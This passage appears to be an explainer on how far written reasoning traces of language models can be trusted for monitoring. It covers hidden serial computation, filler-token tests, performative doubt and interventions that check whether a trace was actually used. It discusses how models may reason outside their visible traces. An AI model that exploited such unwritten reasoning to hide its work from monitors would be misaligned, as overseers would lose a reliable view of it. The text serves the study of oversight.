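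OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. However, Sheffield and colleagues found that the amount of serial work public models can do without writing has grown slowly. Better pretraining may therefore help mainly by letting a model do more within the same depth, for instance by recalling a result that an earlier model would have had to derive. If so, long enough serial problems will still require written steps, at least in models that can't feed hidden states back into their lower layers.

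OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they grow more capable, but it calls unwritten reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and the written version may be accurate, but the reader can't be sure that the model had to write it.

### Reading a trace on three kinds of task

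Before reading a reasoning trace closely, it helps to check whether the model needed it. A developer can have the model answer similar problems immediately, then again with filler before the answer. The model may fail these tests because the format is unfamiliar, so failure is weaker evidence than success.

If the model does about as well without a trace, the task is easy for that model. Readers can still check the written argument, and a valid one is a good reason to accept the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model used those steps. Expressions of doubt can also be performative, as R1's were over "New World Order". Readers can infer even less from what the trace leaves out.

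Some hard tasks consist of many small steps that don't depend on one another, such as looking for three numbers in a list that sum to zero. If filler helps with such a task, the model may be doing some of the comparisons without writing them down. A trace that lists 40 pairs doesn't show that the model checked only those pairs, or that it relied on the written sums. A researcher can test whether it relied on the sums by altering one of them and making the model answer immediately. With access to the model's hidden states, the researcher can also look for values that the trace never mentions, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler.

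Reasoning text is more trustworthy as a record when the task is hard and serial. If a model reliably succeeds with its trace but fails when it answers directly or has only filler in place of the trace, it probably passed intermediate results through the text. If those results are in ordinary language and a recalculation confirms them, the reader can reasonably treat them as part of how the model reached its answer. A wrong step followed by a right answer needs investigation, because the model may have recovered the correct value without saying so, or may never have needed that step.

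A reasoning trace is at best a partial log of the work, and it may not explain why the model chose one plan over another. Someone who suspects that a remark in the prompt swayed the answer can test this by deleting the remark and running the model again several times, rather than relying on the trace.
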